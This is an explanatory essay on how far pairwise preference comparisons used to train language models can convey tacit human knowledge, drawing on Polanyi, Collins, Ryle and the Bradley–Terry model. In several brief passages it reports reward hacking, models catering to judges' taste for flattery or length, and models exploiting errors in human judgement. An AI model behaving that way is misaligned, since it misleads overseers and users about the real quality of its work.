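# Which Kinds of Tacit Human Knowledge Pairwise Preference Feedback Can Convey

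## Tacit knowledge and learning from comparisons

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd at once, but their description of the friend's eyes, nose and mouth would fit many other people.

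Polanyi's remark matters for any attempt to automate what people do. Programmers of ordinary software have to spell out every step, so they cannot program a step they cannot describe. The economist David Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. Machine learning offers a way around it, because a system can learn a regularity from examples even if nobody has stated it as a rule.

In pairwise preference feedback, a person looks at two pieces of work and picks the better one, usually without giving reasons, and a developer trains an AI system on many such choices. The choices may convey some of the person's tacit knowledge, but perhaps not every kind. The sociologist Harry Collins, for example, distinguishes knowledge that people merely happen to leave unsaid from knowledge that resides in the body or in a community's practice.

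### How comparisons train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developer first trains it on very large amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then adjusts its behaviour in later stages called post-training. The classic post-training recipe is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT in March 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists its three steps: training on human demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) against that reward model.

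Suppose a user asks for a short note to a colleague whose father has died. In the demonstration step, people write good answers to requests like this one and the model learns to imitate them. In the comparison step, the model writes two notes and a judge picks one. The developer stores the request, the preferred note and the rejected note, but not the judge's reason, which could have been a cliché, a cold tone or an extra paragraph in the rejected note.

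The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each stored pair tends to get the higher number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. In the last step, the language model writes new answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these new answers, so a limited number of human choices can guide training on a much larger number of answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one benefit of separating the reward model from the model it trains.

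Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the same pairs to adjust the language model itself, without a reward model. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the model becomes more likely to generate preferred responses and less likely to generate dispreferred ones. Judges do the same work under either method, but with DPO the developer lacks a separate scorer that can rate answers no judge has seen and can be tested by itself. Some developers use both methods. For Llama 3, released in July 2024, Meta used a reward model to filter sampled answers and then applied DPO, over six rounds.

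Real data collection is more complicated than this outline. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract with a data company, which runs for six weeks and delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract costs about $500,000. Judges often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale. Anthropic's early work used eight points but kept only which answer the judge preferred when training the reward model. Developers also prefer comparisons of the current model's own outputs, so they collect new ones from judges as the model changes.

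Before paid judges start making comparisons, the buyer and the data company agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The judges' choices therefore reflect both their tacit knowledge and much that is already written in the instructions. If a model trained on those choices improves, the improvement may come more from the instructions than from the judges' tacit sense of quality.

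### Other ways to convey what good work is

Pairwise comparisons are one of several ways to convey tacit knowledge to a model, and developers in 2025 and 2026 have combined these methods freely. The methods differ in what they require of people.

| Channel | What a person supplies | Must someone state the standard? | Must the person be able to do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A choice between two outputs | No | No |
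| Demonstration | A finished example | No | Yes |
| Correction | A repaired version of a flawed output | No | Yes, for the part that needs repair |
| Written rubric | A list of criteria for good work | Yes | No |
| Automatically checkable reward | A known answer or a test program | Yes, in a form a computer can check | Not always |
| AI judge | Instructions for a judging model, or past human choices | Usually | No |

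Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties with inferring what people want from demonstrations, even though apprentices have long learned tacit skills by watching. Several different goals can explain the same behaviour, good demonstrations are not always available, the learner struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a surgeon's habits may include compensations for tired hands that the surgeon would not want a robot to copy.

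Rubrics, unlike pairwise comparisons, require someone to write down the criteria for a good answer, and tacit knowledge is by definition what people have not written down. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the developer combines the results into a single reward. This method extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but depends heavily on the AI judge. Automatically checkable rewards require even more explicit criteria. They work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run a test, but they can't assess whether a condolence note is kind.

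According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. The paper cites work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models, so comparisons are not clearly the better choice even where they are widely used. It also cites methods that derive rubrics from pairwise choices. These methods are attempts to put a judge's tacit standard into words after the judge has chosen. Where they succeed, the judge's knowledge was unstated but could have been put into words all along.

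Human comparisons have lost their central place in the published training recipes. Lambert and Timbers date the change to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks the main driver of its R1 model. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and then merge their abilities into one. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, said in a 2026 interview (transcribed by thetranscriptdesk in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that the company had taken algorithms that worked with objectively right answers and applied them to the "messy real world", with the goal of being useful to users. Real-world tasks often have no answer key, so a person or a machine has to judge quality instead.

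Some developers still use human choices to train their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models. It also says that post-training aims to make the models behave in line with a written constitution, so Anthropic uses both an explicit standard and unexplained choices. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a filing under the European Union's AI Act, includes human-preference data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from experienced professionals, interactions with users and synthetic data. It does not name comparisons, but these categories are broad enough to include them.

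None of these documents gives proportions. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the method used to collect it. Large developers probably still use human comparisons alongside other sources, in amounts that outsiders cannot estimate.

### Why comparisons seem to suit tacit knowledge

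The case for comparisons is that the judge doesn't have to explain a preference or keep a scoring scale consistent. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, presents preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better. A reader can choose in seconds and then struggle to say why. Even scoring the poems would be harder than comparing them, since a judge who gives one poem seven out of ten has to keep the meaning of each score steady from one poem to the next. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) presents this ease as the method's main attraction.

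The judge also doesn't have to be able to do the task. According to Lambert, one of the field's core intuitions is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. People who cannot cook, for example, can still tell when soup is bad. If the intuition holds, developers can collect comparisons from far more people than they could ask for demonstrations, and a model may become better at the task than any of its judges.

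Both advantages have drawbacks. A judge who gives no reasons leaves the learner to infer them, and a single choice usually fits many explanations. The preferred condolence note may have been warmer, shorter and free of clichés. The learner can find out which of these features counted only from further pairs in which they vary separately. Lambert concedes that preference data is meant to capture "a broad and diverse function via extremely limited interactions". The data also captures judges' bad habits. Judges can give too much weight to the opening of an answer, favour long answers or reward flattery, and the model readily learns to cater to these habits. The habits are tacit too, since judges act on them without saying so, and pairwise feedback has no way to separate them from good taste.

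The claim that judges need not be able to do the task has limits. It holds for soup because people can taste its faults, but a reader with no medical training who compares two diagnoses may have only the confidence and fluency of the writing to go on. Kaufmann and colleagues report the concern that a system trained on human feedback may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, and this concern is greatest where the judge knows least.

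### Standards, skills and three tests

The soup example also shows the difference between two easily confused kinds of knowledge, standards and skills. A judge uses a standard to tell better work from worse, while a skill is the ability to produce work that meets a standard. The diner has a standard for soup but may have no skill at making it.

A comparison gives direct evidence about a standard, but it doesn't show how to produce work that meets it. It may not even include an example of good work because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A judge given two clumsy poems, for example, picks the less clumsy one. So when a language model writes well after training on comparisons, much of its skill may have come from pretraining, demonstrations or practice against the reward model. It may have learned from the comparisons only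 which of its existing abilities to use, which would still be useful but less of an achievement than learning the craft from them.

Three tests keep these achievements apart.

- Recognise: can the learner rank new items as the expert would?
- Produce: can the learner make work that the expert would accept?
- Extend: does the learner judge rightly when circumstances change?

A man might spend ten years listening to pairs of recordings with a friend who is a professional violinist. She tells him which performance in each pair is better, but never why. By the end he may rank new recordings almost exactly as she does, and so pass the first test. He would still fail the second, because her verdicts have not taught him to play the violin. A reward model is in much the same position. It can rank two condolence notes, but it returns only a number and cannot write a note. Developers routinely give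 reward models a version of the first test by checking them against human choices held out of the training data.

Passing that check does not guarantee passing the third test. The held-back pairs usually resemble the training pairs, but as the language model is trained to score higher, it may drift towards answers unlike any that the judges compared. Pukdee and colleagues describe the familiar result, reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without getting better at the task. Fresh comparisons of the model's latest outputs help, but they correct the learned standard only for the kinds of answers that someone has thought to check.

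The listener could fail in the same way. Perhaps all the recordings were of Romantic concertos, and his friend nearly always preferred the player with the richer vibrato. He might have learned her whole sense of what suits a piece of music, or only that more vibrato is better, and he would have agreed with her for ten years either way. The difference would show only when someone played him a Baroque sonata on gut strings, where she would want hardly any vibrato.

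## The kinds of tacit knowledge and what each implies

The violinist who wants hardly any vibrato in a Baroque sonata might not have said so for several reasons. She may assume her friend already knows. She may hear the difference at once but have no words for it. Or she may have picked up the preference over years among players of early music, whose taste has gradually changed without anyone writing it down. Harry Collins based his classification of tacit knowledge on differences like these because they affect whether anyone could ever put the knowledge into words. Whether her friend could learn her preference from her verdicts alone is a separate question.

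### Collins's three kinds

Collins introduced the scheme in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) and summarised it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* (2011), a reply to two reviewers. In the reply, he writes that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because somebody is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that the learner needs to hear it. A good question is often enough to bring it out.

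Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi worked out what a rider has to do to stay upright. If the bicycle leans by an angle α while travelling at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius r such that

r ∝ v² / α

When a bicycle leans more, the rider has to steer a tighter curve to stay balanced, and at higher speed a wider curve is enough. Nobody can ride by working this out on the move. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes a magazine article in which Collins remarked that a robot with faster reactions might be able to. So the knowledge can be written down, and people can't use it in that form only because they are too slow.

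Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's practice, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic. In a passage that Amidon quotes in *Troubling the Tacit* (2022), he writes that shifting gears is much the same in every country but traffic is not. A cyclist in a new city has to learn what a driver's glance means there and who really gives way. Taber's *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013) discusses another of Collins's cases, how close one may walk to a stranger without seeming rude or threatening. The norm is unwritten, varies from place to place, and changes over time.

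The three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to a learner, who acquires any of them by spending time with someone who has it. Collins admits that his own earlier writings didn't separate them. He later distinguished them by asking which kinds someone could make explicit in principle. He concludes that this is possible for relational and somatic knowledge, but not for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that no series of small steps leads from what people know now to an explicit account of it. He allows that a genius might explain the social tomorrow, and compares the social to gravity in Newton's day, which had plain effects but no known mechanism.

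Some reviewers depart from Collins's account. Amidon says somatic knowledge cannot be made explicit, which contradicts Collins. Stephen Henry, a physician, reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* (2011). He reads Collins as having shown that collective knowledge can never become wholly explicit, which is a stronger claim than Collins makes.

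Henry's medical examples are still useful. A doctor who is running late may fail to notice that a patient is annoyed. This knowledge is relational, because either of them could have brought it up. The patient's knowledge of when her rash began is somatic. She can't say exactly when it started because people don't sense small changes in their body temperature or any change in their antibodies. In a study by Henry, a patient said she was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one. She was drawing on collective knowledge of what counts as kindness in a doctor.

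### The earlier list of five

Collins had earlier drawn up a longer list from his study of physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) named five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on by visiting each other's laboratories.

| Category in 2001 | Why the learner lacks it | Place in the 2010 scheme |
|---|---|---|
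| Concealed | The expert guards a trick of the trade, or a journal has no space for it | Relational |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different variables, so one doesn't think to tell and the other doesn't know what to ask | Relational |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures fall short, but pointing, demonstrating or feeling works | Relational |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without noticing that it matters | Relational |
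| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | Somatic or collective |

Amidon reports that the 2010 book classifies the first four kinds as relational knowledge. The classification of the fifth is an inference. Collins wrote in 2001 that reductionists expected the physics and chemistry of the body and brain to explain such abilities one day, while others held that language is irreducibly social. Whatever the reductionists are right about would now count as somatic knowledge, and the rest as collective knowledge.

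The longer list is more helpful than the shorter one here because the relational kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how well feedback can convey them. Comparisons work best for mismatched salience, since the judge's choice depends on whatever the judge cares about and the learner doesn't have to know what to ask. They come close to conveying ostensive knowledge but fall short, because a judge can only pick out a whole item, while a teacher can point to the seam or the crackle in the sound. An unrecognised habit of the hand affects the judge's choices only if it has a noticeable effect on the finished work.

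In 2001, Collins also defined tacit knowledge as something scientists can pass on through personal contact. The visitors he described watched, asked questions and handled the apparatus. Pairwise feedback removes nearly all of that contact and conveys only which of two outputs a person prefers.

### Connoisseurship, skill and knowing how

Collins sorts knowledge by the reason it goes unsaid. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi had already distinguished skill from connoisseurship, a distinction that applies across all three of Collins's kinds. Swimming is a skill, while connoisseurship is a trained ability to tell one quality from another. Wine tasters have it, and so does a doctor who can pick out an abnormal heart sound that a student with the same stethoscope misses. Polanyi thought that a master teaches both by example rather than by precept. He added that connoisseurship persists in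 science and technology only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement.

Like the diner eating soup, a connoisseur has a standard without the skill to meet it, but the connoisseur's standard is more refined. A taster who picks the better of two glasses is exercising connoisseurship, so comparisons sample it directly, while they sample skill only through its products. But Polanyi's masters do more than give verdicts. The student doctor hears a description of the sound, listens to many chests beside someone who can hear it, and learns where to put the stethoscope. So although people learn connoisseurship by example, this is no evidence that they can learn it from verdicts alone.

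The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the better-known distinction between knowing how and knowing that, which is knowledge of facts, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting facts or maxims and then applying them. He pointed out that a person can consult a maxim well or stupidly. If doing it well meant consulting a further maxim, that consultation would need another, and nobody would ever act.

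If Ryle is right, a judge's know-how is an ability rather than a store of unspoken sentences, so a developer who collects comparisons has no hidden text to recover. The learner needs the judge's ability to discriminate between answers, and a reward model that ranks them as the judge does has at least the beginnings of it. But Ryle required more than matching performance. He distinguished know-how from mere habit, in which each performance copies the last. His mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark keeps adjusting and would be ready for an emergency. The extend test matters because a learner that agrees with the judge only on familiar pairs may have nothing more than a habit.

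Ryle also wrote that a competent critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew. This counts against the main attraction of comparisons, which rests on Lambert's intuition that judging is far easier than doing. Lambert's view fits soup, which people can judge without knowing how to cook, while Ryle's fits medical diagnoses, which an untrained reader can't reliably compare.

### Putting into words and conveying by comparison

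Whether people can put their knowledge into words does not determine whether their pairwise choices will convey it.

Suppose a baker prefers one of two loaves because its flour came from a mill that has promised her a discount. She could explain this in a sentence, but a learner who sees only photographs of the bread could study her choices for years without finding out about the discount. The discount is hidden context, a fact that affects the judge's choice but is missing from the data.

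The reverse also happens. Cheng (2026) observes in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that no geometrical term quite fits the shape of a watermelon, but anyone can see that it is more like a cantaloupe than a banana. Henry's patient similarly ranked two doctors for kindness, although Henry says no one could write a universal formula for patients' satisfaction with their doctors.

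Putting knowledge into words requires a vocabulary that the speaker and listener share. A comparison can convey a quality that nobody can name, but only if certain conditions hold. The quality that influences the judge must be present in the items in a form the learner can detect. It must also vary from pair to pair independently of anything else that could explain the judge's choices. Finally, the standard must stay the same while the comparisons are being collected.

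Henry confused the two questions in his review. He argued that no machine could reliably identify a rash that changed colour or moved around the body, because a person would have to supply the collective knowledge of what counts as a rash. Developers have since used labelled photographs to train image classifiers to sort skin conditions, without first writing down what counts as a rash. Labels are not pairwise choices, but for both, the lack of a written rule is weak evidence that a machine can't learn from examples.

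### The master baker

Bread-making draws on several kinds of knowledge. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described a Japanese company that wanted to build a home bread-making machine. One of its developers trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that the baker twisted the dough as he stretched it. Nonaka and Takeuchi argued that the company had made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit and put it into the machine and its manual.

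Collins and Rodrigo Ribeiro tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* (2007). They made bread with and without a machine and compared the human actions involved. They concluded that the machine copied the mechanical side of "just a few" special kinds of action, and that people supplied the rest. They call such a device a social prosthesis. Like a wooden leg, it works because the people around it make up for what it can't do.

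By 2011 Collins was writing that much of the master baker's work can be mechanised. This is compatible with the earlier statement, which describes a particular machine, not what some machine could do. He makes an exception for the judgement of tolerance, or how far a loaf may fall short and still pass, which he says is collective knowledge.

Suppose a learner receives thousands of pairs of finished loaves, each with the baker's pick. The baker may never have thought to mention the twist, and his picks don't describe it. But a learner that bakes its own loaves might discover it by chance, because the baker would start picking the loaves made from twisted dough. His feel for the dough is somatic, and a finished loaf doesn't show what his fingers were doing. A machine might manage without that feel by weighing and timing.

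Pairwise comparisons alone don't convey tolerance, which is knowledge of how flawed a loaf can be and still be acceptable. However many comparisons the learner collects, they only rank the loaves, and the better of two may still be too burnt to sell. To find the threshold, the learner needs another kind of answer, such as accept or reject, or pairs that include a loaf the baker has already called barely acceptable. The threshold also depends on circumstances. Customers accept worse bread during a flour shortage, and a grand hotel has stricter standards than a school canteen.

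Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, as they do in baking. Whether comparisons can convey a craft like baking may therefore have a different answer for each kind of knowledge it involves.

### Finitely many verdicts, many standards

Even qualities that show plainly in the work raise an old difficulty. Collins takes it from Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which he describes in *Refining the Tacit* (2013) as a dominant role model for his career. If someone is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, the natural answer is 10, 12, 14, 16. But a person who hears "add a 2 each time" might write 82, 822, 8222, and a cheering crowd would go on with "who do we appreciate?" All of these continuations fit the numbers given. A longer statement of the rule doesn't settle which is right, because the new words also need interpreting. In Thornton's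 account, Collins concludes that something beyond any stated rule makes one continuation the right one, and he calls it a shared form of life, or tacit knowledge.

The same argument applies to verdicts on quality, as Wittgenstein's own example of a tailor illustrates. In his 1938 Cambridge lectures on aesthetics, which survive in his students' notes, he asked how a person who knows about suits behaves at a fitting. Such a person says that the suit is too short, or tells the tailor to leave it as it is, rather than exclaiming at its beauty. A good cutter may say nothing and just make a chalk mark.

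An apprentice might learn only which coat in each pair the cutter prefers. After fifty pairs, the choices may fit "longer sleeves are better", "sleeves should reach the wrist bone" and "sleeves should be as men are wearing them this year" equally well. If every sleeve in the shop happened to be on the short side, all three standards lead to the same choices. A coat with sleeves down to the knuckles would test the first standard, and a change of fashion would distinguish the other two. More pairs rule out more standards, but any finite number of pairs leaves more than one that fits.

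The chalk mark shows how little evidence the apprentice has, since it indicates where the fault lies and roughly how large it is. Wittgenstein's cutter also first learns explicit rules about lengths and widths, and learning them refines his judgement until he can say that a coat is wrong even though it obeys the rules. Something similar may happen to paid judges who study a long instruction document before comparing anything.

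The usual reply is that real apprentices never consider most of the rival standards. W. V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that creatures could learn nothing from examples without some prior sense of which things resemble each other, and that people largely share theirs. Wittgenstein raised the worry in the *Philosophical Investigations* that a teacher who gives examples leaves the pupil to guess the essential thing. He answered that the teacher gives the pupil every explanation the teacher can give to himself. Thornton thinks Collins overlooks this answer and so invents a gap that something mysterious must fill.

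The reply explains why teaching by example works as often as it does, but how far it applies depends on the learner. The same fifty verdicts might convey a standard to one learner but not to another. The cutter and his apprentice both have wrists and see coats in the same town. A language model has read a great deal of human writing, so it may group condolence notes much as a person does, and a few thousand choices could then teach it much of the standard. But it may not group sleeves by how they hang the way a person would.

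### Disputes about the categories

Critics have objected to each of the three kinds. Taber doubts that relational knowledge is tacit at all. A cook who keeps a recipe secret knows it explicitly, and her apprentice just doesn't know it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the category worth studying for much the same reason, since secrets show how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit can be. Collins's 2011 account partly answers the objection, because until someone spells relational knowledge out, it looks and feels like the other kinds, and the learner needs contact with a person who has it. Feedback has to work from the learner's position, and from there Collins's answer seems right.

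Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, want a different name for the relational kind and question its definition. They also point out that one person's intellectual tacit knowledge seems to have no place in the scheme. A mathematician's hunch about which approach will work might be an example. They suggest that knowledge can move from one kind to another, and they ask anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit to say for whom and when. Collins had already written in 2011 that knowledge can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another. Specifying for whom and when is useful for preference data, because one judge's feel for a helpful answer may later become a written rule that other judges apply, and the stored choices will look no different.

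Thornton mainly criticises Collins's use of the word "explicit". Collins recognises four ways of making knowledge explicit: saying more, recoding it, building a machine that does the task, and explaining the task scientifically. On this account, a robot that can ride a bicycle makes cyclists' knowledge less tacit, even if they have never heard of the robot. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and concludes that Collins has classified tasks rather than what people know about them. Collins's 2011 reply does not fully answer this objection. He wants to analyse knowledge as "stuff" that passes around but also holds that only humans know anything, and he concedes that something in this position is "not quite squared-away".

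Thornton's point applies to machine learning too. A learner might satisfy the baker by methods unrelated to his. Success on the produce test would then show that the feedback was enough to reach his standard, but not that it had conveyed his skill.

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, would replace collective tacit knowledge with a fully social account, in which people's interactions explain their shared understanding without any knowledge that belongs to the group. Taber agrees that such knowledge requires society, but not that it is located in society. Collins had likened brains linked by speech to one big neural net. Taber objects that people are connected only now and then, through noisy channels, and have to interpret what others say.

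The dispute affects how to interpret disagreement among judges. If Collins is right, judges draw on a common practice, and some of their disagreement comes from mistakes about it. If Turner and Taber are right, judges may have only personal standards that overlap, and a reward model fitted to all of them could represent a taste that no actual judge has.

Charles Lowney, the other Polanyi Society reviewer, argued in *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit* (2011) that craft judgement doesn't divide neatly between body and society. He asked whether the body or the culture determines the right next chord for an improvising jazz musician. Collins replied that Lowney had misread him by assigning whole activities to single kinds. A martial artist who took a baseball bat to an opponent would win, but not by a legitimate move, because the community decides which moves count. This reply clears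 up the misreading but doesn't settle the jazz question. If years at the keyboard shape a pianist's sense of which chord is right, part of the standard comes from the skill, and a learner who gets only verdicts has no access to that source.

Cheng makes the opposite objection to Collins, that not even bodily skill can be written down in principle. The butcher Cook Ding, in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, constantly adjusts his wrist, pressure and blade to one another, and Cheng argues that no set of if-then rules can capture variables so tightly coupled. This is a good reason not to expect a useful manual, but a weak objection to Collins, who also counts scientific explanations and working machines as explication. Equations routinely describe coupled variables, and Polanyi's bicycle formula is a simple example.

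### Predictions for the three tests

Collins calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge weak, medium and strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit. If words and comparisons convey knowledge under different conditions, there is no reason to expect the same order of difficulty for pairwise feedback. The conditions for comparisons suggest the following results.

| Kind | Recognise | Produce | Extend |
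|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Good if the unsaid point shows in the items, otherwise poor | Possible if the learner can find the trick by its own trials | Poor, because the learner lacks the reason |
| Somatic | Good if the data include what the judge senses | Poor without practice | Fair while bodies and conditions stay the same |
| Collective | Good for the community and period that the judges come from | Good only for a learner that can already work in the medium | Poor once norms shift, unless new verdicts arrive |

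Relational knowledge is the easiest kind to state, but it may be the worst suited to comparisons. A learner could rank the baker's loaves correctly as long as the discounted mill's flour happens to be darker, then rank them wrongly once another mill sells dark flour. One sentence from the baker would have prevented the mistake. Where people can say what they know, asking them should work better than collecting their choices.

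For somatic knowledge, the prediction depends on Polanyi's distinction between connoisseurship and skill. A taster's palate is connoisseurship, and a learner could come to rank wines as the taster does if its data include the relevant chemistry, but photographs of the bottles wouldn't be enough. Riding and kneading are skills. A learner that practises can use verdicts on its own attempts to tell which were better, but it has to generate the movements itself. What it learns should last fairly well because human bodies change slowly, though a standard of comfort learned from young judges may not suit older people.

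Collective knowledge should do well on the recognise test, although its label of "strong" might suggest otherwise. Members of a community apply its norms whenever they choose, even if none of them could state those norms, so their choices provide plenty of evidence of what the norms are. Producing acceptable work is a separate ability, and a language model has a large advantage here over a learner that starts from nothing, because pretraining has already taught it to write. The extend test should be the hardest, because norms change. A model trained on last year's choices learns last year's norms, and those choices can't show that people have since begun to find a once-polite phrase cold.

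## What comparisons determine mathematically

The predictions for the three tests assume that a learner can infer a judge's standard from the judge's choices. How much of the standard it can infer is partly a mathematical question. Most published results start from a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. They cover what a learner could infer from any number of choices that follow the formula, and what happens when the choices don't follow it.

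### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose the buyer for a pottery shop looks at bowls two at a time and picks the one she would rather stock. The model assigns each bowl a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If bowl A has a score of 2.1 and bowl B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1.1. Since e^−1.1 is about 0.33, the buyer picks A with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Every extra 1.1 triples the odds of picking A, from even to 3 to 1 and then to 9 to 1.

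A learner works in the opposite direction, from the buyer's choices to the scores that make those choices most probable.

The size of a gap therefore comes from the buyer's inconsistency. If she picks A over B three times out of four, the gap is 1.1. If she picks A every time, any large gap fits her choices well and a larger one always fits slightly better, so perfectly consistent choices would convey the order of the bowls but not the distances between them.

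### What fitting the model recovers

Pukdee and colleagues start with the probability that the buyer prefers one item to another, for every pair, without assuming that she has scores in her head. They then ask when a set of Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce those probabilities. This is possible only if the odds multiply along a chain. If she picks A over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, she has to pick A over C at 9 to 1. A buyer who picks A over C at only 4 to 1 may have sensible tastes, but no set of scores matches them exactly.

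When the data fit the Bradley–Terry model, training on enough choices provably recovers the right probability for essentially every pair that judges compare. When the data don't fit, training settles on the closest Bradley–Terry model, with closeness averaged over pairs and frequent pairs counting for more. So two developers who employ the same buyer but show her different pairs could end up with different scores, however many choices each collects.

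The paper tests two artificial sets of preferences, one that follows the model and one that violates it but has the same closest match within the model. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were approaching the same target in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second, and part of the second error would remain even with unlimited data. Pukdee and colleagues suspect that the model fits poorly when someone has produced the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, as happens when developers turn corrections into pairs.

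How much data a learner needs depends partly on the margin, the true difference between two scores. The learner ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the difference is smaller than the difference itself, so close pairs require more precise estimates, and therefore more data, than obvious ones. This is a problem for connoisseurship, where the fine distinctions are the valuable part and take the most data to learn.

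The other is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the items. If the buyer compares tea bowls only with tea bowls and serving bowls only with serving bowls, the learner cannot tell how she ranks a tea bowl against a serving bowl, however many choices she makes. A few mixed pairs would connect the two groups, but everything the learner knows about how the groups compare would then depend on those few pairs.

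Pukdee and colleagues looked for the same effect in real preference data. They trained scorers separately on four public datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The scorers trained on two safety-focused datasets, which had low connectivity to the test set, got 74% and 75% of the test pairs right. Those trained on a third dataset, which had the best connectivity but smaller margins, got 78% right, and those trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs got 82%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

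### An order without a pass mark

Adding 10 to every bowl's score changes none of the probabilities, because 12.1 − 11.0 is still 1.1. With language models, judges normally compare two answers to the same request, so even adding a different constant to the scores for each request leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs and its effects on behaviour, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

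Pairwise choices show which of two items a person prefers, but not whether either is good enough. A baker's picks between loaves therefore cannot convey his tolerance for imperfect ones. Similarly, a lenient buyer who would sell every bowl and a strict buyer who would discard them all could make identical choices between bowls.

A fixed reference item solves this problem. The buyer compares every new bowl with the same bowl, one she has judged barely acceptable, and the learner sets that bowl's score to zero. If a new bowl's score is positive, she would usually prefer it to the reference bowl, so it can go on sale. This works only because she made an absolute judgement about the reference bowl, which the comparisons then extend to other bowls. She would also need a separate reference for each context, such as tea bowls and serving bowls, unless she is willing to compare across them.

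Another solution is to let judges reject every answer. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) add this option and define an answer's score as the log-odds that a judge would choose it over rejecting everything. A score of zero is then the bar for "good enough for this request", and that bar can be higher for a factual question than for a poem. They note that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already let judges mark both answers as invalid, but its creators removed those examples before training.

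Rho and Lee tested their method on film reviews, using a very small language model to write them and a sentiment classifier in place of a human judge. Their results also show that a learned pass mark can fail more often when the system chooses from more candidates. When the system wrote one review for each of 1,000 prompts, 104 unacceptable reviews scored as acceptable. When it wrote 32 per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the number rose to 210, because each extra candidate was another chance for a review with a mistakenly high score to be selected. Working in two batches of 16 with a stricter threshold reduced the number to 63, with a small loss in average quality. It is unknown whether human judges would apply the reject option as consistently as the classifier did.

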